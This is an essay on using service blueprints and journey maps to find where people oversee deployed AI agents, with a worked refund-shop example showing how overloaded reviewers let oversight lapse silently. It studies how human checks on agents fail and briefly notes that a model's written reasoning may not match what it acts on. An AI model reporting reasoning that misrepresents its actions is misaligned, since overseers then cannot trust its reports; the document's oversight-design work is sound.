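# Service Blueprints and Journey Maps as Methods for Finding Where Humans Oversee Deployed AI Agents

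## Service blueprints, journey maps and oversight handoffs

Service blueprints and journey maps are diagrams that show how a service works, step by step. A service blueprint has a row for each party's actions, in time order, and lines marking what the user can see. A journey map shows the service from the point of view of one person going through it. Designers use both to plan new services and to find faults in existing ones. The methods were developed for hotels, banks, museums and delivery firms, where people did most of the work. Companies now give some of that work to AI agents, systems that take actions, such as issuing a refund or editing a file, as well as producing text.

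Companies that offer agents often say that a person stays in charge. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the July 2025 announcement of an agent that works through tasks on its own virtual computer, OpenAI told users that "you're always in control". The agent would request permission before consequential actions, and the user could interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) quote this promise as a concise statement of a common belief they think is wrong, that putting a human in the loop is enough to accomplish oversight.

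If a company says a person checks its agent, a diagram that gives every party a row ought to help show where in the service that person appears. It is much less certain that the diagram would help anyone notice if the checking stopped. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether drawing a blueprint uncovers lapsed oversight, so the evidence for the method is mostly indirect.

### The shoeshine blueprint

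Lynn Shostack developed blueprinting in the early 1980s, and her 1984 article *Designing Services That Deliver* explained it with a street-corner shoeshine. The shoeshiner brushes the shoes (30 seconds), applies polish (30 seconds), buffs (45 seconds) and collects payment (15 seconds). Shostack called the two-minute total the standard execution time. She set the acceptable execution time at five minutes, the longest customers would tolerate before they thought worse of the service.

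She marked the polishing step as a fail point, a place where the service may go wrong, because the shoeshiner may put on the wrong colour of wax. The diagram also shows the remedy, which is to spend 45 seconds cleaning the shoes and then polish them again. With one such mistake the job takes three and a quarter minutes, still well within the five allowed. The customer has no reason to complain about the wait, so a proprietor who relied on such complaints would never learn of the mistake.

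The line of visibility runs below these steps. Designers call the area above it, where everything happens in front of the customer, frontstage, and the area below it backstage. Shostack put choosing and buying supplies below the line, because the customer never sees this work even though the shine depends on it. A fault on the customer's shoes can therefore start backstage, for example with a badly chosen wax.

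The times in a blueprint deserve more attention than they usually get. If a blueprint allots two minutes to a review, and someone measures how long reviews actually take, a manager can see that a reviewer is spending only three seconds.

### The five rows and three lines

The later standard form comes from *Service Blueprinting* by Bitner, Ostrom and Morgan (2008), who had taught the technique to companies for over a decade. The form has five components, stacked as rows, and three dividing lines. Their worked example is a one-night hotel stay, and the table shows the part in which a guest hands over luggage and checks in.

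| From top to bottom | What it holds | In the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence | Tangible things the customer meets | Bag cart, staff dress, desk, paperwork, key |
| Customer actions | Each step the customer takes | Gives bags to the bellperson; checks in |
| *Line of interaction* | | |
| Onstage employee actions | What contact staff do in the customer's sight | Greets the guest and takes the bags; processes registration |
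| *Line of visibility* | | |
| Backstage employee actions | What contact staff do out of sight | Takes the bags to the room |
| *Line of internal interaction* | | |
| Support processes | Work by people and units who do not deal with customers, and the systems behind them | Registration system |

Time runs from left to right on a service blueprint, and each moment reads downward from the customer's action. When a guest checks in, a link crosses the line of interaction to the desk clerk, who processes the registration, and another link runs down to the registration system the clerk needs to do so. Bitner and colleagues call each crossing of the line of interaction a "moment of truth". Sleeping and showering are also on the blueprint, but no link leads down from them because no employee takes part.

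The luggage is the more useful example for studying oversight. The guest sees a bellperson take the bags and later sees someone deliver them. In between, the bags travel below the line of visibility, so the guest cannot tell a careful porter from a careless one unless the bags fail to arrive. Similarly, a customer often sees the request to an AI agent and its answer, but not any review that happens between them.

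Visibility in this scheme depends on what the customer can see, so Bitner and colleagues count a telephone call with a customer as backstage work, even though the customer takes part in it. The same problem arises when a person quietly takes over a typed conversation from an agent, because the customer is then dealing with that person and may not know it.

A team first decides which service and which group of customers to map. It lays out the customer's actions, then the work of contact staff, then the support processes and the links, and usually adds the physical evidence last. The format is deliberately flexible. For an internet or kiosk service, Bitner and colleagues suggest replacing the onstage employee row with one for technology, and an airline with both check-in machines and check-in staff might need both rows. Adding a row for an AI agent would be a small extension of this. They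 also suggest special symbols for fail points.

Some of their advice on running the exercise applies directly to lapsed oversight. They tell teams to write down disagreements about how the service works, since these usually point to trouble worth exploring. If the operations manager believes that a supervisor reads every refused claim and the supervisor believes that the software samples them, some refused claims may be going unread. They also insist that organisations keep finished blueprints up to date. An old blueprint that shows a reviewer is evidence that someone once intended a review, but weak evidence that the review still happens.

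### Journey maps and touchpoints

A journey map has a narrower subject. Følstad and Kvale (2018), in *Customer Journeys*, reviewed 45 research papers from before 2013 and found that they used terms inconsistently. The papers agreed that a customer journey is the service process as the customer sees it, usually a series of steps or touchpoints, but some journeys ended at a purchase and others continued through years of loyalty. Thirty of the papers used the word "touchpoint", and only eight described or defined it with any care. Some used it to mean a moment of contact between customer and provider, others meant the channel or place where contact happens, such as a website or a building, and a few did not separate the two. For tracing oversight, the better definition is the first, a moment of contact between a person and a service. For example, a help page with a "speak to a person" button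 is a channel, and the touchpoint is the moment when a customer presses the button, whether or not anybody answers.

Service blueprints and journey maps overlap, and practitioners sometimes conflate them. Følstad and Kvale distinguish them by focus. A blueprint covers both the customer and the organisation behind the service, including its backstage actions and support processes. A journey map centres on the customer and shows much less of the organisation, but it can record what the customer needs, feels and struggles with. One map in their review plots satisfaction across an amusement park, from the car park to the thrill rides. Another, which follows blind and partially sighted people on a shopping trip, records two problems that a bus company's own blueprint could easily have omitted: bus numbers are hard to see, and some drivers give no help.

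A journey map can show whether a person who has been refused something manages to reach a human. It tends to miss reviewers whom that person never meets, so finding them requires a service blueprint.

Service blueprints and journey maps can describe either an existing service or a proposed one. Følstad and Kvale distinguish mapping a service "as is" from designing one "to be", and Bitner and colleagues allow for blueprints of both current and desired services. A reader who finds a human check on a diagram should therefore ask which kind of diagram it is. Even an "as is" map usually merges many people's experiences into one typical sequence, and the actual journey in a given case can differ from the one the provider planned while the map stays the same.

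### What human oversight consists of

Neither diagram defines oversight, so a designer may label almost anything "oversight". Specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law developed a useful definition at a week-long seminar in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that the seminar defined oversight as the human activity of monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system runs, to reduce risk sufficiently. This requires a person who can change or stop what the system does.

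The definition requires that a person be able to both follow an agent's work and intervene in it. Someone who reads the agent's log but cannot alter anything is only an observer. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to stop it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) develops the seminar's work into a full framework. For anyone mapping a service, its most helpful distinction is between the architecture of oversight and the process. The architecture is static and consists of the task, the AI system, its users, its overseers, and the tools and rules around them. The process is the flow of information between these parts as overseers monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene.

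In their hospital example, an AI tool examines CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist uses the tool to make a diagnosis, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the system's performance over time. This arrangement is the architecture. The process begins when the radiologist notices a false alarm, judges it a danger to the patient, overrides the tool and changes the report. It continues if the safety officer hears of the error and looks for a pattern across many scans. If the safety officer never hears of it, the architecture is unchanged, but the officer is overseeing very little.

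The framework defines people by role, and one person may fill several roles. The radiologist, for example, both uses the tool and oversees it. This overlap is routine with AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents ask for approval from the user who set the task, so the same person has to pursue a goal and check how the agent pursues it. A blueprint with separate rows for "user" and "overseer" may suggest an independent check when one busy person fills both roles.

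Gaube and colleagues also separate oversight by what it acts on. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, like the radiologist's report. Systemic oversight covers many cases together and may lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A company whose only overseer is a technician who reads monthly totals can truthfully say that people oversee its agent, but a customer who hears this will probably imagine someone looking at individual cases. A map should record which types of oversight the company has.

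The framework then lists the conditions for the process to work. For monitoring, overseers must receive the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, they must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and there must be an action that would help at that moment. A blueprint can easily show that a supervisor has a dashboard, but someone has to investigate separately whether the supervisor notices the warning on it.

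There is a little evidence that writing such arrangements down is worthwhile. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a form and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, software scores applicants from recorded interviews. Documenting the roles and decision thresholds revealed a risk that responsibility would be spread across two formally designated overseers, with neither clearly accountable. Ideally, a service blueprint would reveal similar risks. But the researchers completed the form themselves for illustrative cases. They identified a risk in a design and did not test whether the form could reveal that checking had stopped in a working service.

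### Oversight handoffs and silent lapses

The places to look for oversight on a map are the points where control passes from one party to another. Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum use "handoff" broadly in *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*, for changes in which one type of component replaces another in a system, as when AI takes over labelling images from people. An oversight handoff is more specifically a point where a decision, or responsibility for checking it, passes between an AI system and a person.

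A silent lapse is a point where an organisation has assigned oversight on paper, but the oversight does not happen or has no effect, and nobody is alerted. The lack of an alert distinguishes it from an ordinary failure. If an agent stops and waits for approval from someone who has left the company, work piles up and someone soon asks why. If the agent waits ten minutes and then carries on, the service runs as smoothly as before and the approver's absence may go unnoticed for months.

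Oversight can also lapse when someone is there to provide it. Passi and Singh call oversight nominal when a pause button, approval prompt or progress report makes a system look supervised, but the conditions people need to intervene are missing. Gaube and colleagues describe the same danger as an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

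Four kinds of handoff recur in deployed services. An imaginary online shop, with an agent that handles refunds, can supply an example of each.

| Handoff | Who starts it | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for approval | The agent | It asks a supervisor to confirm a refund of $900 before paying |
| The agent escalates a case | The agent | It cannot match a parcel to an order and passes the customer to an employee |
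| A person interrupts | An overseer | A supervisor sees it refund the same order twice and stops it |
| An affected person asks for a human | The customer | A customer refused a refund asks for an employee to look again |

Approval looks the safest of these because the action waits for a person, but it becomes impractical when there are too many actions to approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long, complex sequences of them, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. It also advises agent developers to use performance data to decide when approval requirements can be relaxed. This is sensible, but it means that planned changes can make a blueprint of approvals out of date. Mitchell and colleagues describe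 "approval fatigue", in which users who are prompted frequently stop paying close attention to what they approve. If an approval log records only the click, a reviewer cannot tell from it whether the supervisor studied the $900 refund.

What the approver sees matters as much as how often the prompt appears. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, argues that "human in the loop" covers very different roles: approving a plan, confirming a transaction, watching a stream of activity, and inspecting the finished work. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in one command. In the shop, a supervisor who approves "refund customers affected by the delayed shipment" has not checked the list of customers.

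Escalation moves the whole case, and the quality of the transfer varies. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes how three commercial products handle it. Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes the conversation history and relevant variables to a human representative. Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary of what it attempted. Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the full history in the same email thread. The paper finds no evidence in any of the three that the person receiving the case has understood it. A blueprint of each product would correctly show an arrow from agent to employee, but the arrow would not show whether the employee understood the case.

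The harder problem with escalation is that employees can judge only the cases the agent passes on, and the rules for passing them on may change. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of OpenTable, the restaurant-booking company, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that the company can adjust when staffing is tight. This is a reasonable practice, and nothing suggests that OpenTable's oversight has lapsed. But if someone raised a threshold during a busy week and forgot to lower it, fewer cases would reach employees, and the blueprint would still look the same.

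The agent neither pauses nor asks, so interruption depends entirely on the overseer watching and understanding enough to know that something is wrong. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. An overseer who had to read that much for every simple question would soon stop reading. If nobody has pressed the stop button for six months, it is therefore hard to tell whether the agent has behaved well or nobody has been watching.

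The people who run a system can easily leave an affected person's request off the map they draw of it. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg included such requests in her talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, where she listed forms of human involvement ranging from approving outputs to using a stop button to having a human examine a result after someone contests it. Langer and colleagues report that the seminar's group on self-driving vehicles worked through a case with two handoffs to the same remote overseer, who looks after a fleet without watching it continuously. Vehicles escalate critical situations to the overseer, and passengers, who have no other way to intervene, can also contact the overseer, so a vehicle's request and a passenger's call may arrive at the same time.

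A journey map suits this last handoff because the person who asked for help can usually say whether anyone answered. In the shop, the refused customer can report that an employee called Dana replied within the hour, but not whether Dana had the authority to overturn the refusal or could only see what the agent had decided.

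## How to draw human oversight on a blueprint

The standard blueprint has a row for Dana, the employee who answered the refused customer, but no place to record what Dana could see or change. Several published methods add AI to the diagram, and some also add marks for oversight. These help the mapper decide where to put the box, but most of the useful information about the oversight has to go in a note beside it.

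### Adding a row for the agent

The smallest change is to add a row for technology. The Center for Services Leadership's *Service Blueprint* (2020), a blank template from Arizona State University, puts this row between the customer's actions and those of contact employees, and keeps the other usual rows and lines. An airport check-in machine that prints boarding passes would go in this row, and so would an agent that chats with customers and may decide whether they get $900 back. The two would look the same on the blueprint, because the template has no mark for a decision or for a person who checks one.

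Ajala and Atariani go further in *AI-Driven Service Blueprints As a New Methodological Tool for HCAI Experience Design* (2026), a position paper for a workshop at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. Atariani describes their notation in more detail in *AI-Driven Service Blueprints*, a post for software developers. A separate AI row shows the model's inputs, outputs and confidence, and where people oversee it.

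Atariani's example is a website that moderates posts. A user submits a post, and the model labels it safe or harmful, with a confidence score. In the human row, a moderator reviews posts with low scores and posts that users contest. A governance row covers logging decisions and looking for patterns, such as many complaints about posts the model had labelled safe.

The governance row is the best part of the blueprint for finding lapses in oversight, because the complaints in it are evidence about posts that no moderator saw. The confidence score is less dependable because it sends a post to a moderator only when the model's confidence is low. If the model misclassifies a post with high confidence, no moderator reviews it, and the diagram shows no sign of a problem.

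The proposal is untested, and Ajala and Atariani call it "a conceptual framework and critical reflection rather than a fully implemented system". Atariani has since described an early prototype that takes a blueprint written as structured data and uses a fine-tuned model to flag possible problems, such as steps where AI decides without human review. Because the prototype works from the blueprint, it might detect that a review is missing from the diagram, but it cannot detect that people no longer carry out a review shown there.

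Kars Alfrink's workshop exercise, *Mapping Use-time Contestability Loops*, begins with the person affected by a decision. It is for designers of AI systems in cities who want people to be able to challenge decisions while the system is in use. The blueprint has five rows, for the actions of users, frontline workers, back-office workers, the AI system and third parties. It keeps the lines of interaction and visibility and adds a "line of internal responsibility", where the system hands an action to an external or auxiliary system. If a shop's agent pays refunds through an outside payment company, this line marks a place where the shop's staff may no longer be able to undo a payment.

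The mapper first identifies the person the service is for, who may never operate it. In Alfrink's example, a system that detects stray rubbish in the street serves residents who want to get rid of their waste. The mapper lays out their actions in order and lists what the service must do to support each one, whether a machine or a person does it. The mapper then adds two user actions, "understand system decision" and "request human intervention", wherever they are most likely to happen, and specifies how the system must respond to each.

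That final instruction matters most because it requires the designer to draw more than a "speak to a person" button. The designer also has to show who in the frontline or back-office row receives the request and what that person does about it. If nobody can say who that is, the team has found a gap before a customer does. However, the blueprint shows how an envisioned system will work, so a completed loop is evidence only about the planned journey.

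Related work has other aims. Griffel's *Adding diagnostic and orchestration layers for AI integration* (2026) extends customer-service blueprints mainly to find routine work that AI could take over. *Towards Modeling Human-Agentic Collaborative Workflows* (2024) adds agents, with their roles and trustworthiness, to BPMN, a standard notation for business processes.

### What brings a person in

The mapper also has to decide what kind of human involvement to draw in the rows. In *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich (2025) describe six modes of human involvement in services such as technical support and machine maintenance. They derived the modes from public documents about products from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow, by asking who was responsible for each activity and what caused the task to pass to a person or to the AI.

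| Mode | What the AI does | What brings a person in |
|---|---|---|
| Human-augmented | Offers information and suggestions | A person does the whole job anyway |
| Human-in-command | Prepares a complete answer or action | Every case needs a person's approval |
| Human-in-the-process | Runs most of a workflow | The workflow stops at a step reserved for a person |
| Human-in-the-loop | Works alone until it reaches its limits | The AI escalates the case |
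| Human-on-the-loop | Handles whole cases | A supervisor who is watching decides to step in |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Handles whole cases | Nothing does |

The right-hand column is the one to copy onto a blueprint, because the names in the left-hand column cause confusion. People use "human in the loop" loosely, but Wulf and colleagues reserve it for escalation. A note such as "agent escalates when its confidence is below 60%" is much harder to misread. ServiceNow's Virtual Agent usually transfers a conversation to an employee when its confidence falls below roughly that level, if an employee is available. That condition also belongs on the blueprint, along with what happens when no employee is available.

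Wulf and colleagues choose a mode based on how complex and unfamiliar the task is, how much harm an error could do, how reliable the AI is, and how much work the arrangement gives the person. They want a person to approve every output for the riskiest tasks, and would take people out entirely only for repetitive, low-risk work in which the AI is more than 95% accurate. The 95% threshold looks like a rule of thumb, and it doesn't account for volume. At that accuracy, an agent makes an average of one mistake a day if it handles 20 cases and 50 if it handles 1,000.

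They are more careful about the reviewer's workload. Approving everything takes the most attention per case, so they recommend it for short queues. They think escalation suits a large volume of standard requests with rare exceptions, because the expert has little to do until a hard case arrives and then has to concentrate intensely for a short time. If exceptions become common, the reviewer has to concentrate that intensely all day.

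The framework is a reasonable vocabulary for design, but its evidence consists of companies' descriptions of their own products, and Wulf and colleagues leave testing the modes in real operations to future research. Their example of human-in-command shows why that testing matters. Salesforce's software drafts a reply, and an employee can edit it or send it with one click. Wulf and colleagues treat this as a human validation gate, but an approval click does not show that anyone read the reply.

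### The record for each handoff

A mapper can combine these pieces into one procedure, though nobody appears to have tested the combination.

1. Draw the customer's steps for one kind of case, including Alfrink's two extra actions, even if the service does not yet support them.
2. Give the agent a row of its own and split it at the line of visibility. The agent's messages to the customer go above the line, and its actions in the payment system go below.
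3. Mark every oversight handoff.
4. Draw the path of the cases that never reach a person, and write the daily number of cases on every path.
5. For each handoff, record what triggers it, who receives it, what that person sees, how long they have, what they can change, and what trace is left. Fill this in once from the policy and once from the logs and the people who do the work, and date both versions.

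Wolpers (2026), in *The A3 Handoff Canvas*, proposes a similar record for teams that use AI in office work. It has six parts: the split of tasks, inputs, outputs, validation, the response to failure, and what to log. He observes that "I review it" does not define a task, and that when the human's role is this vague, people drift into passing on the AI's output. He also warns against filling in the record to justify what the team has already done. None of the six parts covers how much time a checker has, which is a serious omission where cases arrive all day.

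The trigger should be a rule that someone else could apply, with its current threshold, such as "refunds over $500, or with agent confidence below 60%" rather than the looser "unusual refunds." The entry for who receives the case should list a role and its backup, since a queue assigned to "the refunds team" may have no one responsible for it on a Sunday.

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, is a useful starting point for describing what the reviewer sees. It recommends that each review request include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the agent's actions. But all of this can come from the agent's side, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cautions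 that a model's written reasoning may not match the strategy it acts on. The record should therefore also include whether the reviewer can open the original evidence, such as the customer's photograph of a broken lamp.

A blueprint needs to show both how many minutes of attention the reviewer can give each case and how long the case can wait before the decision takes effect or becomes hard to undo. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which proposes a design for enforcing rules on agents as they run, focuses on the wait. In its example, an agent that places purchase orders must get a person's decision on any order of €50,000 or more. If nobody answers within 600 seconds, the system refuses the order.

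Besanson estimates the wait with a standard formula from queueing theory, which assumes that cases arrive at random and that handling times vary. If λ cases arrive per hour and each of c reviewers can finish μ cases per hour, the average wait is

W = P / (cμ − λ),

where P is the probability that a new case has to wait at all. With a single reviewer, P is λ/μ, the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. Take a reviewer who needs six minutes per case and so can finish 10 an hour. When 6 cases arrive per hour, the average wait is 9 minutes. It is 24 minutes at 8 cases and 54 minutes at 9, and at 10 or more the queue grows without limit.

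This reviewer would have to be free for more than a third of the shift to keep even the average wait within Besanson's ten minutes. A manager looking for savings would probably cut that spare time first. If someone later relaxed the agent's escalation rule so that 9 cases arrived per hour instead of 6, the average wait would be six times as long.

The record also needs an entry for what happens if no reviewer responds in time. Besanson insists that the system refuse the request, because a system that approves whenever reviewers are busy has no check when it most needs one. Refusal works for a purchase order, since the company can usually place the order again the next day. It is less suitable for a refund, because it decides the case against a customer who may never learn that nobody looked at it. AWS mentions passing unanswered cases to a second reviewer, which seems fairer for refunds.

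A reviewer who "can override" an agent can often change less than the phrase suggests. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, pause the workflow, withdraw the agent's access to tools, undo actions it has prepared, and switch to manual working. A reviewer who can only correct the case on the screen may correct the same mistake forty times in a week while the agent keeps making it.

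For the trace, AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the reviewer's reasons, and the time of the decision. Reid and colleagues would also gauge how carefully people decide by tracking how long each case stays open in front of the reviewer, how often reviewers override the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. Reid and colleagues note that oversight can be overloaded without anyone noticing, long before a particular failure slips through, so it makes sense to collect these figures while everything seems to be going well.

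Gaube and colleagues' oversight form records much of the same information, including the signals an overseer receives, how often monitoring happens, the rules for deciding, and the reasons for each decision. Their hiring example lists limited time and the large number of applicants as reasons the software's failures might go undetected, but it gives no figures for either. Including those figures would make the shortage of time visible on the form.

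### A refund agent in numbers

In this invented example, an online shop's agent decides 1,000 refund requests a day and gets 50 wrong. It flags 100 cases for a human reviewer, including 20 of the 50 errors. The flagging is somewhat useful because one in five flagged decisions is wrong, compared with one in thirty of the rest.

The reviewer has 270 minutes a day for the flagged cases. A proper check, which means opening the order and reading the messages, takes 6 minutes. The reviewer checks 40 cases properly, which takes 240 minutes, and spends the remaining 30 minutes glancing at the other 60 for half a minute each. The errors are spread evenly across the flagged cases. A proper check finds 75% of the errors in the cases checked, and a glance finds none. These two rates are assumptions, and measured rates could come from experiments on people checking automation.

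| Where the errors are | Errors | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| In the 900 cases the agent did not flag | 30 | 0 |
| In the 60 flagged cases that got a glance | 12 | 0 |
| In the 40 flagged cases that got a proper check | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 50 | 6 |

The reviewer catches 6 errors out of 50, or 12%. The same result comes from multiplying the share of errors that the agent flags, the share of flagged cases that get a proper check, and the share of errors that a proper check finds:

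20/50 × 40/100 × 75% = 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.75 = 12%.

The blueprint shows all of this as a box labeled "human reviews flagged refunds". The box is accurate in that a person opens every flagged case, every day. The example below shows what the record might contain after the mapper has filled it in twice.

| Entry | From the policy | From the logs and the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Agent is unsure | 100 of 1,000 decisions a day |
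| Who receives it | Refunds team | One person |
| What they see | The case | Agent's summary; the order is on another screen |
| How long they have | Same day | 270 minutes in total; a proper check of all 100 would take 600 |
| What they can change | Can override the agent | This refund only; cannot pause the agent or alter its flagging rule |
| What trace is left | Review logged | "Reviewed", with times of opening and closing |

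The time entry reveals the problem fastest, because 600 minutes of work cannot fit into 270. The opening and closing times then show that the reviewer copes by keeping 40 cases open for about six minutes each and 60 for about thirty seconds each. Someone who saw only the average of 2.7 minutes might think the reviewer worked quickly but gave every case the same careful attention.

The numbers on the paths show that 900 decisions a day never reach a person, but not that 30 of those decisions are wrong. To learn that, the shop would have to properly check a random sample of unflagged cases. This is tedious, since a hundred such cases would contain only three or four errors, but the shop can't find those errors by looking at the reviewer's queue.

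Some figures here make oversight look better than it is. The reviewer overturns 6 of the 100 flagged decisions, so a manager could conclude that the agent is right 94% of the time even in its most doubtful cases, when the true figure is 80%. Planted errors give a better measure, but they can also overstate how well oversight works. If the shop slipped 20 known errors into the flagged pile, the reviewer would catch about 6 of them, or 30%. That test leaves out the errors that the agent never flags, and the service as a whole would still catch only 12% of the agent's errors.

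Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, generalises the reviewer's difficulty. Let V be the number of items to review, L the time a proper review of one item takes, and C the reviewer time available. Reviewers can review every item properly only if V × L ≤ C. Otherwise, some items go unreviewed or each gets less attention, and in both cases reviewers find a smaller share of the errors. The organisation learns only from the errors they find. In the shop, V × L is 600 minutes and C is 270, so there is time to review 45% of the flagged cases properly. The shop can learn from 6 errors a day, while 44 go undetected.

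Naito describes the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is uncertain how real reviewers behave when time runs short. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

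### Finding the bottleneck

Suppose the shop changes only how much time the reviewer has. The reviewer still opens all 100 cases, which takes at least 50 minutes, and each case upgraded from a glance to a proper check takes another 5.5 minutes. With T minutes, the number of proper checks is (T − 50) / 5.5, up to 100.

| Reviewer's minutes per day | Cases marked "reviewed" | Proper checks | Errors caught, of 50 |
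|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 160 | 100 | 20 | 3 |
| 270 | 100 | 40 | 6 |
| 380 | 100 | 60 | 9 |
| 600 | 100 | 100 | 15 |
| 1,200 | 100 | 100 | 15 |

The second column never changes. If the shop cut the reviewer's day to 50 minutes, oversight would lapse completely but silently, because the log would still record 100 reviews a day.

Up to 600 minutes, reviewer time limits how many errors are caught, and each additional one takes about 37 minutes. Beyond that, more time catches no more errors, because the pile contains only 20 and a proper check misses a quarter of them. The constraint is then the agent's flagging. If the agent still flagged 100 cases but they contained 40 of the errors, the reviewer would catch 12 in the original 270 minutes. With the old flagging, catching 12 would take 490 minutes. Training the reviewer would help less, because even if a proper check found every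 error, the reviewer would catch only 8 in 270 minutes.

Having the agent flag more cases, the obvious fix, can make things worse. Suppose the shop lowers the threshold so that the agent flags 210 cases, which contain 28 of the 50 errors. The reviewer still has 270 minutes and still opens every case, which allows 30 proper checks and 180 glances. The 30 properly checked cases contain 4 errors, and the reviewer catches 3 of them. That is half as many as before, although the number of refunds reviewed has more than doubled.

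The glances are a poor use of time. A reviewer who skipped them could check 45 cases properly and would catch slightly more errors, 6.75 a day on average. The log would then show the other 55 cases as unreviewed, which would look worse on a dashboard but would be accurate and give the manager a reason to act. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. Above that load, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

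The shop could also have a person approve every refund, which Wulf and colleagues call human-in-command. Doing this properly would take 6,000 minutes a day, or 23 reviewers with 270 minutes each, and they would catch 37 or 38 of the 50 errors. Hardly any shop would pay for this, and if a shop required it without hiring anyone, its staff would click "approve" on all 1,000 refunds without properly checking them. It is more practical to require approval only for the costliest cases. AWS adds a tier between acting alone and waiting for approval, in which the agent goes ahead but notifies someone.

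Handoffs can also compete for the same person's time, which is a good reason to draw them on one diagram. Suppose the shop adds Alfrink's "request human intervention", and 11 refused customers a day use it. If the same reviewer spends five minutes on each, 215 minutes remain for the flagged pile, enough for 30 proper checks instead of 40. The change may well be worthwhile, because customers who complain about a refusal can reveal errors that the agent never flagged. But a team that drew the new request on a separate journey map would not see that it had cut proper checks of the flagged pile by a quarter.

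Growth has the same effect, but more slowly. In Naito's model, review work grows by a percentage each year, while hiring adds at most a fixed number of reviewers each year. If the work grows 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. A growing shop that fixed its refund queue by hiring would therefore need to measure the time entry again at least every year.

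## What a blueprint cannot show, and how other mapping methods compare

The record beside each handoff supplies much of what a blueprint leaves out, but a mapper can only write a record for a handoff that is on the diagram, and some standard blueprinting advice makes handoffs easy to miss. Other facts about oversight are hard to show in any diagram that puts steps in time order. Safety engineers have methods that handle some of these facts better.

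### Exceptions

In their workshop guide, Bitner and colleagues tell teams to map the service "as it happens most of the time". A team that tried to draw every exception would never finish. But people usually oversee AI agents by looking at the unusual cases. In the refund shop, nine decisions in ten never reach the reviewer, so a team that followed the rule literally would leave the reviewer out. If the team added the reviewer anyway, the blueprint would give the impression that the reviewer sees the typical refund.

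The guide qualifies the rule with "at least initially", which allows more maps later. It also recommends separate blueprints when groups of customers receive the service differently, such as first-class passengers at an airline's check-in. A mapper can also draw separate blueprints for different kinds of case. The shop might draw one for refunds the agent decides alone, another for refunds it flags, and a third for refusals the customer contests. A flagged refund that arrives on a Sunday, when the reviewer is off, should probably have its own map too. Choosing exceptions by how much harm they could do, rather than how common they are, keeps the number of maps manageable.

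This answers most of the objection, but it does not help with exceptions nobody has thought of, which a human check is partly there to catch.

The advice to write down disagreements helps a little here. When several teams in Bitner and colleagues' workshops blueprint the same simple service from the same written description, the results are rarely identical. If the shop's manager and its reviewer each drew the refund service independently, any difference would be worth discussing. The guide warns teams not to let disagreements derail the exercise, which is sensible when they want to finish a blueprint by the end of the day, but someone looking for lapsed oversight might reasonably abandon the blueprint and pursue the disagreement. However, comparing blueprints won't reveal a mistaken belief that both people share. If the manager and the reviewer both wrongly think that a colleague in another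 office samples the unflagged refunds, both will include that colleague in their blueprints.

### Work as designed and work as done

Even a map of the right cases may describe them wrongly. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) distinguishes work-as-imagined, people's assumptions about how they or others should do a job, from work-as-done, what people actually do. Hollnagel argues that the two will never match exactly. Any description of work takes conditions such as enough staff and working equipment for granted, and those conditions keep changing. A blueprint that a team draws in a meeting room shows work-as-imagined, even if the team labels it "as is".

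The gap tends to be wider when people describe someone else's work. A person who plans their own day soon finds out where the plan was wrong, but a manager who writes a procedure for people in another building gets little feedback, and gets it late. The reviewer's account of reviewing should therefore be more accurate than the manager's, although a reviewer who spends thirty seconds on most cases may be reluctant to admit it.

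Writing about patient safety in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) argue that work usually goes well because people adjust what they do to the conditions, and that the same adjustments occasionally make it go badly. Those thirty-second glances are such an adjustment rather than misconduct. They fit work that would take 600 minutes into a 270-minute day, so no customer waits until the next day.

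This explanation of the reviewer's behaviour is fair, but its optimism is less justified for oversight than for nursing or flying. If a nurse's shortcut goes wrong, the patient may get worse in front of several people. The reviewer gets no signal that a shortcut has gone too far, because the queue still empties when the shop pays a refund it should have refused.

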